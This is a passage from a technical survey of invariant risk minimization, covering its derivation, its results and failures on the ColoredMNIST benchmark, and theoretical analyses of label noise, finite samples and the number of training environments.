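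ColoredMNIST cannot distinguish methods that treat the digit as a cause of the label from methods that treat it as an effect. The first kind look for features with a stable P(Y|feature), and the second kind look for features with a stable P(feature|Y). Behnam and Wang take the second approach and report about 99% accuracy on a ColoredMNIST dataset. Their labels must be less noisy than the original's, because no classifier could average 99% with 25% label noise. In the original, the digit meets both criteria because the mix of digits is the same in every environment. If 80% of the digits in a new environment were high, P(label 1 | high digit) would still be 0.75, but P(high digit | label 1) would rise from 0.75 to 0.92. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise say that matching features within each label could in principle solve ColoredMNIST as well as IRM does, but would fail if the mix of digits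 changed.

### Correlation shift

Many papers describe ColoredMNIST as an example of "correlation shift" instead of concept shift. The term comes from *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), which divides the features of an image into those that determine the label and those that do not. It assumes that each label is equally common in both environments and that the label depends on the determining features in the same way. Among the other features, those that occur in only one environment, such as a drawing style that is new in the test data, produce "diversity shift". Those that occur in both environments but have a different relation to the label in each produce correlation shift.

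For such a feature z, write p for its probabilities in training and q for those in the test. The amount of correlation shift is

½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

where the integral covers the features that occur in both environments. The square root gives less weight to features that are rare in either one, and the result lies between 0 and 1. For the colours of ColoredMNIST, the integral becomes a sum over red and green. Each colour makes up half the images, and a red image has label 1 with probability 0.85 in the pooled training data and 0.1 in the test. The correlation shift is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.1 between the two training environments. Ye, Li and colleagues do not have the colour handed to them in practice. They train a network to tell the environments apart and apply the formula to the features that it learns.

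The formula uses P(Y|z), the probability of the label given one feature, whereas concept shift concerns P(Y|X), its probability given the whole image. Either can change without the other:

- With clean labels, the colours of ColoredMNIST still have a correlation shift of 0.75, but there is no concept shift.
- In the confounded version, the colours have a correlation shift of 0, because colour alone never predicts the label, but P(Y|X) changes as much as in the original.
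- If two groups of annotators follow different rules, P(Y|X) changes, but the assumption of a shared labelling rule excludes this case from correlation shift.

Later authors have changed the term's meaning. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of a family of additive models, describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that causes both the label and some of the features. This confounded graph is only one possible source of correlation shift.

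*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines correlation shift as a change in P(z|Y) and describes this as consistent with the earlier definition, but the two definitions can give different answers. In the confounded version of ColoredMNIST, 35% of images are green in the first training environment and 70% in the test environment, whatever their label. P(z|Y) changes, so this is correlation shift under the paper's definition, although colour and label are uncorrelated in both environments.

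Li and colleagues also draw an arrow from the animal to the background in the cow example, though they concede that the presence of a cow does not lead to grass. This simplification is reasonable for prediction, because an arrow from label to colour can produce the same data as a selection process. But it would give wrong answers about interventions, such as how moving the cows affects the landscape.

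## Invariant risk minimization and its first test on ColoredMNIST

In both ColoredMNIST and the small regression problem from the first section, the rule that works in every environment is less accurate in training than a rule that fails in other environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to find the stable rule anyway, using only the fact that the data come from several environments. The regression problem is simple enough that we can calculate by hand what IRM and competing methods learn.

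### Why other methods miss the stable rule

In the regression problem, X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Fitting Y by least squares separately in each environment gives these weights:

| Features used | Weight | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
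| Both: weight on X₁ | 1/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both: weight on X₂ | σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a regression on no features is equally stable, but it always predicts the mean, so it is of little use. A method must therefore select for accuracy as well as stability.

The mean squared error of a rule aX₁ + bX₂ is

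R = [(a + b − 1)² + (1 − b)²] · σ² + b²

The stable rule has a = 1 and b = 0. ERM averages the errors of the two environments, which is equivalent to setting σ² = 15 and gives the weights of 1/16 and 15/16 reported earlier.

A more cautious approach is to minimize the error in the worst training environment. The bracket in the formula is never negative, so no rule does better in the second environment than in the first. Minimizing the worst error therefore means fitting the second environment alone, which puts a weight of 20/21 on X₂, slightly more than ERM does. Some versions of this approach first subtract a baseline from each environment's error, so that noisy environments don't dominate. If the baseline is the variance of Y, the first environment becomes the worse one, and the weight on X₂ is 10/11. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any solution of this kind is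 also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. In this example, minimizing a weighted average is equivalent to fitting a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20, so no baselines can bring the weight on X₂ below 10/11.

Other methods, common in domain adaptation, look for features that have the same distribution in every environment. X₁ fails this test because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The variance of a combination aX₁ + bX₂ is [(a + b)² + b²] · σ² + b², which is the same in both environments only if a and b are both 0. The test therefore rejects every linear feature that could help predict Y.

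Invariant causal prediction, an older statistical method, instead requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment. This also rules out the stable rule, whose errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Requiring equal risks is even worse in this example, because by the formula for R, the two risks are equal only if a = 0 and b = 1, which means predicting Y from X₂ alone. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which proposes a method based on equal risks, acknowledges that the method fails in this way when the noise in the label varies between environments.

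All three of these methods require some quantity to be equal across environments even though it differs between them. For the stable rule, the best way to use X₁ is the same in every environment.

### The IRM objective

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The combined predictor, written w∘Φ, is invariant if the same w is optimal in every environment, meaning that no other classifier that takes only Φ(X) as input has a lower risk in any of them.

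For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best classifier predicts the average label given the features. A representation therefore allows an invariant predictor exactly when

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment

for every feature value h that the environments share. When labels are 0 or 1, this average is the probability of label 1, so the condition means that there is no concept shift given the features. In ColoredMNIST, the digit bit satisfies this condition and colour does not.

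IRM looks for the most accurate invariant predictor:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

Without the constraint, this would be ERM with equal weight on each environment. The constraint excludes unstable features, and minimizing the sum excludes stable but useless predictors. In the regression problem, the two errors of the stable rule add up to 30, compared with 1.875 for the pooled rule, so satisfying IRM's constraint makes the training error 16 times as large.

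The objective is hard to optimize because each constraint contains another optimization problem. Whenever training changes Φ, we would have to find the best classifier for the new features in every environment to check whether w is still optimal.

### From IRM to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues simplify the problem until ordinary gradient descent can handle it. They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

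Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)]

Here D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy.

The squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment works badly as D, even in the regression problem, though it is the obvious choice for a linear classifier and squared error. Suppose Φ outputs X₁ and cX₂, and w weights them 1 and 0. The stable solution is c = 0. If c is tiny but not zero, least squares can undo the scaling with a very large weight on the second feature, which makes the distance very large too. In the first environment, D is 0 at c = 0, but about 83 at c = 0.1 and 1.7 at c = 1, so gradient descent would push c away from 0.

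The solution is to define D without calculating the best classifier. In least squares, a classifier w is optimal exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so D can be the squared difference between the two sides. In the example, D = c²σ⁴, which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

Training could still bring the penalty close to zero without making the predictor any more invariant. Repeatedly halving every feature and doubling w would shrink D but leave the predictions the same. Because Φ can adapt to any non-zero w, we can prevent this by fixing w at a convenient value. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors, w can be a single number, so they set w = 1. Φ then outputs one number and is the whole predictor, and w is a dummy used only to calculate the penalty.

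With w a single number, the difference between the two sides of the normal equations is, up to a constant factor, the derivative of the risk with respect to w. This derivative exists for other losses too, which gives IRMv1, the practical version of IRM:

minimize Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)²] over Φ

The penalty measures how quickly the risk in each environment would change if we multiplied the predictor's outputs by a number w slightly above or below 1. As Ahuja and colleagues explain, squared error and cross-entropy are convex in w, so a derivative of zero at w = 1 means that no rescaling, large or small, would reduce the risk.

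In the regression problem, the derivative for the rule aX₁ + bX₂ is twice

[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] · σ² + b²

This can be zero for two different values of σ² only if the bracket and b² are both zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The only rules with no penalty in either environment are therefore always predicting 0 (a = 0) and the stable rule (a = 1). The stable rule has the lower error, so IRMv1 approaches it as λ grows.

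In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) tested this on finite samples from a larger version of the problem, with five causes, five effects and three environments. They trained each method with 20 random settings and chose among them using validation data from the training environments. At test time they shuffled the effects between examples, so the effects no longer helped prediction. In the noisiest environment, the mean squared error was 24.2 for ERM, 21.3 for IRMv1 and 19.9 for a model trained with the effects already shuffled. In the least noisy one, the errors were 1.62, 0.20 and 0.05.

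IRMv1 did not beat ERM on a simplified version of the cow and camel problem, where both had error rates of 40% to 50%. In that problem the animal's features determine the label, so IRM has no concept shift to detect.

### What the penalty measures on ColoredMNIST

In a classifier such as the one for ColoredMNIST, Φ outputs a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the label is 1. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 makes every prediction more confident, and a number between 0 and 1 makes every prediction less confident. The penalty therefore checks whether the classifier is, on average, too confident or not confident enough in each environment.

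Take a classifier that reads only the colour and has learned from the pooled data that colour is right 85% of the time. Its logits are ±1.73. For a rule like this, the derivative is the size of the logit times the gap between confidence and accuracy:

- First environment: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087, so the classifier is overconfident.
- Second environment: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087, so it is underconfident.

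No single rescaling can correct both errors. A classifier that predicts from the digit with 75% confidence is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

The squared-derivative penalties for the colour classifier add up to only 0.015, while its total training cross-entropy is 0.28 lower than the digit classifier's. The colour classifier therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective than the digit classifier unless λ is above about 19.

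A penalty of zero is also a weaker condition than invariance, because it requires only one average per environment to be zero. Too much confidence on some images can therefore cancel out too little on others. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) describes IRMv1's restriction to linear classifiers as a fundamental flaw, and in some problems this restriction leads IRMv1 to learn the wrong rule.

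### The 2019 experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM generalizes to new environments when the model is linear and the training environments are numerous and varied enough. For neural networks, they rely on an experiment with ColoredMNIST instead of a proof.

Their networks were small and fully connected, with two hidden layers. *Fishr* (2021), which reused the original settings, reports that for IRMv1 each hidden layer had 390 units and training took 501 steps, each using all 25,000 images from both environments. Kamath and colleagues add that λ started at 1 and then rose sharply. In the chosen settings, it rose to about 91,257 after 190 steps. By the calculation above, a λ of 1 is too small to make the digit classifier preferable, so the first stage was close to ordinary training.

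The paper compares IRM with ERM and with an ERM network that was given greyscale images and so could not use colour. The table gives each method's mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs, and the calculated accuracies of two simple rules.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
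| Colour rule (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Ideal digit rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network clearly relied on colour, but its training accuracy was 2.4 percentage points above the colour rule's 85%. That excess amounts to about 1,200 of the 50,000 training images, far more than chance would produce. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out that any training accuracy above 85% indicates memorization, so the network must have learned the random label flips of some individual images.

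IRM's training accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was 49.8 points higher. Its accuracy fell by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 points for the greyscale network and 75 for the colour rule, which suggests that the IRM network still used colour a little. Its test accuracy also varied more from run to run than the other networks' did.

The greyscale network's accuracy of 73.0% was two points below the ideal of 75% because it misread some digits. Under 25% label noise, a network that identifies the digit bit correctly in a fraction r of images has an expected accuracy of 0.25 + 0.5r, so 73.0% corresponds to r = 0.96. IRM's accuracy was another six points lower.

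*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* later tested two of the alternatives from the regression problem on ColoredMNIST, using the same network settings. Minimizing the worst training risk failed here too, with 88.9% accuracy in training and 22.3% in the test. Penalizing differences between the training risks, which picks the wrong rule in the regression problem, gave 71.5% and 68.7%, about as good as IRM. The penalty does better here because ColoredMNIST has the same label noise in every environment, so the digit rule has equal risks across them.

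### Why ColoredMNIST suits IRM

In ColoredMNIST, the correct rule is known to be the digit rule, and anyone can remove the colour to train a network without the spurious feature. For photographs of cows, nobody knows the best possible score, and the background is much harder to remove cleanly.

Two environments are also enough to identify colour as unstable, as Kamath and colleagues prove for their two-bit version of the dataset. A representation can keep the four combinations of digit and colour separate or merge some of them, and they checked the average label for every possible merged group. For any two different colour-flip rates, the only groupings with stable averages are those that separate high digits from low ones and those in which every label average is halfway between the two classes. Only the first kind helps with prediction. More environments of the same type would not narrow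 the choice further. The theorem for linear models is much more demanding because the number of environments it requires grows with the number of features.

Failure is also easy to see, because a model that relies on colour scores below chance on the test set. In most datasets, a modest drop in accuracy could have several causes, such as blurrier images or unfamiliar objects.

These features also make ColoredMNIST an unusually favourable test for IRM. The dataset was designed so that ERM would fail and the training environments would contain the information IRM needs. The experiment is good evidence that IRMv1 can make a neural network ignore a strong spurious feature, but it doesn't show how often real datasets meet these conditions.

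### Tuning and timing

The experiment's main weakness is how the researchers chose the settings for IRM. They trained 50 networks with random settings and, according to Kamath and colleagues, picked the one with the highest minimum accuracy across the two training environments and the test environment. They set the ERM network's settings arbitrarily. A developer without test data could not have chosen this way, so the 66.9% shows that good settings exist, but not that anyone could find them from the training data.

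Kamath and colleagues therefore looked at the full range of results across random settings, using squared error as the loss. IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM, so its advantage does not depend on one lucky setting. But when they picked the network that did best on IRMv1's training objective, its test loss was notably worse than that of always predicting 0, the midpoint between the two classes. Model selection also affects comparisons with other methods.

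When λ rises is especially important. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* varied the timing and got the best results when λ rose after roughly 100 passes through the data. If λ rises before the network has learned any useful features, the network can reduce the penalty most easily by giving the same output for every image. If λ rises too late, the network has begun to memorize the training labels. Once it predicts almost every training label correctly and with high confidence, rescaling its outputs hardly changes the loss, so the penalty is close to zero whether or not the network uses colour. In the same paper, plain ERM eventually reduced the IRMv1 penalty on ColoredMNIST, even though the penalty was not part of its objective.

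The paper suggests raising λ when the network starts to overfit, which a developer can detect without test data. However, this idea came from watching training runs on ColoredMNIST, and the paper leaves testing it on another task to future work.

Later work confirms that a low penalty on the training data does not guarantee good test performance. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) argues theoretically that IRM turns into ERM when the network overfits, and reports that even slightly larger networks or smaller training sets make IRM methods perform much worse. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), several methods reach similar training penalties on ColoredMNIST but differ noticeably in test performance.

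Even without overfitting, the IRMv1 objective is difficult to optimize. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) maps this objective for the two-bit problem and finds that it often increases along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one. Gradient descent that starts from a colour-based classifier can therefore get stuck before it reaches one based on the digit.

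### How invariant the network was

Test accuracy is only an indirect measure of invariance, so Arjovsky and colleagues also tested invariance directly by plotting the probability of label 1 against the network's output for each environment. For an invariant predictor, the curves for the three environments would coincide. The IRM network's curves were closer together than the ERM network's, but they separated at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this is because few images produce such outputs, which makes small differences between the training environments hard to estimate and so hard to remove. The curves also had shapes that a linear classifier cannot always reproduce, so a penalty that allowed for nonlinear classifiers might do better.

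The experiment also can't show that this type of invariance is the only one that works. Matching the overall distribution of features across environments would not help, because red and green are equally common in every environment. But matching features within each class, the alternative that Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, would show that colour is unstable, because 80% of images with label 1 are red in the first training environment and 90% in the second.

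## What theory says invariant risk minimization will learn

The 2019 experiment tested the IRM principle together with an optimizer, a network and a finite set of images, so its results cannot show which of them caused a success or a failure. Theorists have since calculated what IRM would learn given exact probabilities. For ColoredMNIST with its original settings, it would learn the digit rule. Changing the label noise, the sample or the set of environments can change this result.

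### ColoredMNIST as two bits

Kamath and colleagues study a two-bit version of ColoredMNIST in which the learner receives only the digit bit D and the colour bit C, so it cannot misread a digit or memorize an image. D, C and the label Y each equal +1 or −1. A predictor φ assigns a number to each of the four combinations of D and C, and its loss is half the average of (φ − Y)².

Because of the symmetry between the two classes, the predictors that matter here all have the form φ = w₁D + w₂C. With the original settings (η = 0.25, and p = 0.2 and 0.1 in training), they are:

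| Predictor | Digit weight w₁ | Colour weight w₂ | Average training loss | Test loss (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| IRM | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

IRMv1 is based on a simplified form of IRM, called "linear IRM" below, that allows only linear classifiers on top of the features. Linear IRM learns the same predictor as full IRM here.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses the same two-bit structure with logistic loss and a penalty on large weights. In this model, ERM gives the larger weight to whichever bit agrees with the label more often in the pooled training data, which in ColoredMNIST is the colour.

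An ERM classifier that uses colour can do well in one new environment and fail in another. If the labels have no noise, ERM still gives colour some positive weight, but always less than it gives the digit, so the classifier makes no mistakes in any environment.

Li also shows that when ERM is limited to the colour rule and the digit rule, it selects colour with probability at least 1 − exp(−nΔ²/8), where n is the number of training examples and Δ is the difference between the two bits' correlations with the label. For ColoredMNIST, Δ = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so with 1,000 images ERM selects the wrong rule with probability at least 99.3%, and this bound rises with more images.

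### A failure with cleaner labels

Linear IRM can do worse than ERM on a problem that looks easier. Kamath and colleagues lower the label-flip rate η to 0.1 and use training environments with p = 0.2 and p = 0.25, so the digit predicts the label better than color does in both.

| Predictor | Digit weight | Colour weight | Loss at p = 0.2 | Loss at p = 0.25 | Loss at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
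| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM ignores colour, as intended, but linear IRM uses it more than ERM does. The reason lies in the condition that linear IRM imposes. It requires only that no rescaling of φ would reduce the risk, which for squared error means

E[(φ − Y)φ] = 0 in every training environment

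Write a = 1 − 2η and b = 1 − 2p for the correlations of the digit and the colour with the label. For φ = w₁D + w₂C, the condition becomes

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b

The two environments have the same a but different values of b. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂, which allows two cases:

- If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is either 0 or a. These are the zero predictor, which always predicts 0, and the invariant predictor that full IRM finds.
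- If w₂ is not 0, then w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)).

The solutions in the second case use colour, so they are not invariant. They exist only if a² > ½, which means that η is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. ColoredMNIST has η = 0.25, so it does not expose the problem. Léon Bottou, a co-author of the original IRM paper, supplied this derivation.

The condition allows these solutions because errors on different images can cancel. On the scale from −1 to 1, linear IRM predicts 0.956 for a red 7 and 0.294 for a green 7, while the true averages in the first training environment are 0.946 and 0.385. The prediction is slightly too high for red 7s, which are common, and much too low for green 7s, which are rarer, and the two errors cancel. In the test environment the true averages are 0 and 0.976, so both predictions are badly wrong, but the errors still cancel exactly.

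Adding a third environment with the same η rules out no further solutions, because for a given φ the left-hand side of the condition is linear in p, so if it is zero at two values of p it is zero at all of them. Additional environments matter only because they change the training loss, and linear IRM picks the solution with the lowest. The loss is about 0.085 + 0.331p for the colour-using solution and a constant 0.18 for the invariant one, so linear IRM picks the wrong solution whenever the average p in training is below about 0.29. Strengthening the penalty doesn't help, because as λ grows, IRMv1 moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the linear IRM predictor and relies increasingly on colour.

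The failure is milder than ERM's failure on the original dataset. All three predictors give the digit more weight than the colour, so they assign the same labels, are 90% accurate everywhere, and differ only in confidence. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* makes the general point that accuracy cannot distinguish an invariant predictor from one that uses colour a little, so researchers should also report the loss. The counterexample does not depend on squared error, since Kamath and colleagues find the same kind of failure with cross-entropy when η is below about 0.077.

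They also trained neural networks on images coloured according to the counterexample, with 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so IRMv1 lost the clear advantage it had on the original dataset but was not worse than ERM, as the exact calculation predicts. When they selected the network with the best training objective, both methods did about as well as the zero predictor. IRMv1 did worse relative to ERM in a network with separate branches for shape and colour, which is closer to the two-bit model. The failure was clearest when they also swapped the roles of the two features, so that colour was the stable one, and it was generally harder to see with cross-entropy.

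*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* proposes a repair that changes which quantity must stay constant. It requires the average prediction for each label, E[φ|Y], to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E[φY] be the same. In the two-bit model, E[φY] = w₁a + w₂b. Because b differs between environments and a does not, E[φY] is the same in every environment only if w₂ = 0. This single linear equation therefore removes the colour at any noise level and has no unwanted solutions.

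In return, MRI-v1, unlike IRM, needs the mix of labels and the distribution of the invariant features to be constant across environments. The paper tested both methods on a ColoredMNIST variant with η = 0.1 and training values of p = 0 and 0.2. With the same improved optimizer, MRI-v1 had a test cross-entropy of 0.29 and IRMv1 had 0.47, although their accuracies were almost equal, at 90% and 91%.

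### What happens with finite samples

Exact constraints are a problem when the data are a sample. Kamath and colleagues start with three environments in which η = 0.25 and p is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Full IRM and linear IRM both learn the digit predictor. They then change the rates slightly, to imitate sampling error:

| Environment | True η | Perturbed η | True p | Perturbed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
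| First | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.251 | 0.3 | 0.302 |

Errors of this size are typical of samples of several thousand images. Linear IRM now learns the zero predictor, because its two weights must satisfy three equations, and once the rates are slightly off, only zero weights do. With the first two perturbed environments alone, there is still a useful solution, with weights of about 0.40 on the digit and −0.08 on the colour. An additional environment can therefore make the exact constraint harder to satisfy, even though it provides more information.

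IRMv1 uses a penalty instead of an exact constraint, so it allows some error. In the same example, it behaves almost identically on the true and perturbed environments while λ is small, but as λ increases, it abruptly switches to the zero predictor on the perturbed ones. In theory, λ should grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, but no one can determine that rate from the data. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reports that networks trained on image data using IRMv1 with its usual penalty also often collapsed to zero predictors, even when the penalty began only late in training.

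A looser test of invariance can make the opposite error and accept features that are not invariant. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) studies a method that searches for a label's direct causes by testing which sets of variables have a stable relationship with the label. The method can succeed only if the sample is large enough for the test to distinguish invariant sets from the others, and no tuning helps below that threshold. The required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of variables.

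Ahuja and colleagues avoid exact constraints by allowing the IRM penalty to be as large as a small number ε. They then ask how many examples are enough for ERM and for this version of IRM. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set of |H| models, the loss is at most L, the gradient used in the penalty is at most L′, and the guarantee may fail with probability δ. Under covariate shift, both methods come within ν of the lowest possible risk if the number of examples exceeds

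ERM: (8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)

IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ)

For a large set of models, the first of IRM's two terms is larger than the second and only slightly above ERM's bound. With a million models and δ = 0.05, the difference is about 4%. Neither method has a clear advantage, because both have the same target, E[Y|X]. These bounds give sufficient sample sizes, but either method might need fewer samples.

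When some features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it, the two methods approach different predictors. As the first section explained, ERM stays biased however much data it has. IRM comes within √ε of the ideal weights if the number of examples exceeds

(16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ)

Halving ε therefore requires four times as much data. This is the strongest theoretical argument for IRM, but it depends on several assumptions:

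- The label is a linear or polynomial function of the stable features, plus noise that is independent of them.
- The loss is squared error.
- The set of candidate models contains the ideal one and excludes models with weights close to zero.
- The environments differ enough, in a precise sense, to rule out every other model in the set.

The third assumption excludes the zero predictor, which linear IRM collapsed to in the sampling example. The first excludes ColoredMNIST because a flip turns +1 into −1 and −1 into +1, so the noise it adds depends on the digit bit. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models therefore does not cover the two-bit problem, so the Kamath counterexample does not contradict the theorem.

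For polynomials, the required number of environments also grows as nᵖ, where n is the number of input dimensions and p here is the degree of the polynomial. The original ColoredMNIST images have 392 input values, so a polynomial of degree 2 would require more than 150,000 environments. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in Ahuja and colleagues' earlier proof of the linear result. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledged the error in an erratum and corrected the proof, and the main findings did not change.

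### How many environments IRM needs

IRM can fail even with infinite data if there are too few environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model in which each example has invariant features, whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment, and environmental features, whose relationship with the label varies. Both groups of features are normally distributed within each class, and the observed input is a function of both groups that loses no information.

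If this function and the representation are linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. When the number of environments is equal or smaller, the predictor with the lowest IRM objective relies on environmental features.

For example, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1, and their averages for label 1 are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second (with opposite signs for label −1). Each feature's link to the label varies, but their sum averages 3 in both environments, so it looks stable. IRM keeps the sum because it improves accuracy. In a new environment where the averages are −2 and −1, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment could show that the sum is unstable, but with three environmental features, some combination would again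 look stable.

ColoredMNIST has two environments and only one spurious feature, which is a favourable ratio for IRM. A photograph has many background features that could vary, and few datasets have a separate environment for each one. In some cases, a predictor that uses only environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

The count is not the whole story, because environments can also be too similar. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how far apart the environments are by a separation γ, based on how much the average spurious features differ between them for the same invariant features. In a linear model with normal distributions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

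k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of invariant ones and |E| is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed in each, so the total stays the same. Doubling the separation cuts the total to a quarter. If the same scaling held for ColoredMNIST, training on p = 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.1 and 0.2 would reduce the data needed by a factor of 64.

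If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. However large γ is, identifying these features also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction. In the two-feature example, the environments do not differ in the direction of the sum.

### Distant environments and the overlap condition

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result. They construct a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's penalized objective but fails in new environments. The construction has three steps:

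1. Draw a ball around the average environmental features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all the training examples.
2. For inputs inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. For all other inputs, use every feature, as ERM would.

On the training data, this is almost identical to the ideal predictor. With dₑ environmental features, the fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

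exp(−dₑ · min(r − 1, (r − 1)²)/8)

where r > 1 sets the size of the balls. For 1,000 features and r = 1.5, that is less than one example in 30 trillion. The IRM penalty is proportional to the square of this fraction, so it is practically zero. In an environment far from all the training environments, however, nearly every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

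The theorem shows that the IRM objective allows such predictors, but not that gradient descent would find one. Its construction also needs training environments that occupy separate regions far from the test environment. In the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST, every combination of digit and colour is common in training, so there are no unfamiliar inputs on which the predictor could behave differently. The theorem is more relevant to photographs, where a new location can look unlike any in the training set.

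Networks can also avoid the constraint within the training data by learning features that reveal which environment an image came from. IRM compares the average label between environments only for feature values that the environments share, and with such features they share none. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset called CMNIST+ to show this. It keeps the 25% label noise, but 90% of labels are 1 in one training environment and 10% in the other. A network that recognizes the environment can therefore predict 90% of the labels correctly, compared with 75% from the digit.

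Colour helps it do so. Images with label 1 are mostly green in one environment and mostly blue in the other, and images with label 0 are mostly red in both. Once more than 75% of images had the usual colour for their label and environment, IRM's test accuracy fell sharply. Balancing the labels within each environment did not solve the problem.

This weakness does not show up on the original ColoredMNIST because its two training environments are very similar. Someone who sees only the digit bit and the colour can guess which environment an image came from with only 52.5% accuracy. Guo and colleagues propose adding a second penalty that makes the features of each class follow the same distribution in every environment, which forces the environments to overlap. On CMNIST+ with strong spurious correlations, IRM with this penalty did much better than IRM alone.

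Other repairs limit how much information the features can carry. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* studies linear classification problems in which the invariant features determine the label. If the test environment contains values of these features that were absent from training, no method can guarantee good performance, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well. ERM and IRM can also fail when only the spurious features take new values. The paper proves that adding an "information bottleneck", a constraint that favours less informative representations, overcomes many of these failures, because it removes spurious features that the classifier doesn't need.

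Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that overlap of the invariant features is not always necessary, but also describe two situations in which both IRM and its information bottleneck version fail to learn those features. Their method provably recovers them, even from a single environment, but needs counterfactual information about how an example's label would respond to a change in its features. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) compares several variants by how well their confidence matches their accuracy. This match varied least between environments for the bottleneck version, which brings it closest to the original aim of IRM.

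### When full IRM is not enough

Even if a learner could solve full IRM exactly, the most accurate invariant predictor in training might not be the best one elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features, X₁ and X₂, that take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone, but no predictor that uses both features is invariant, so IRM can use only one of them.

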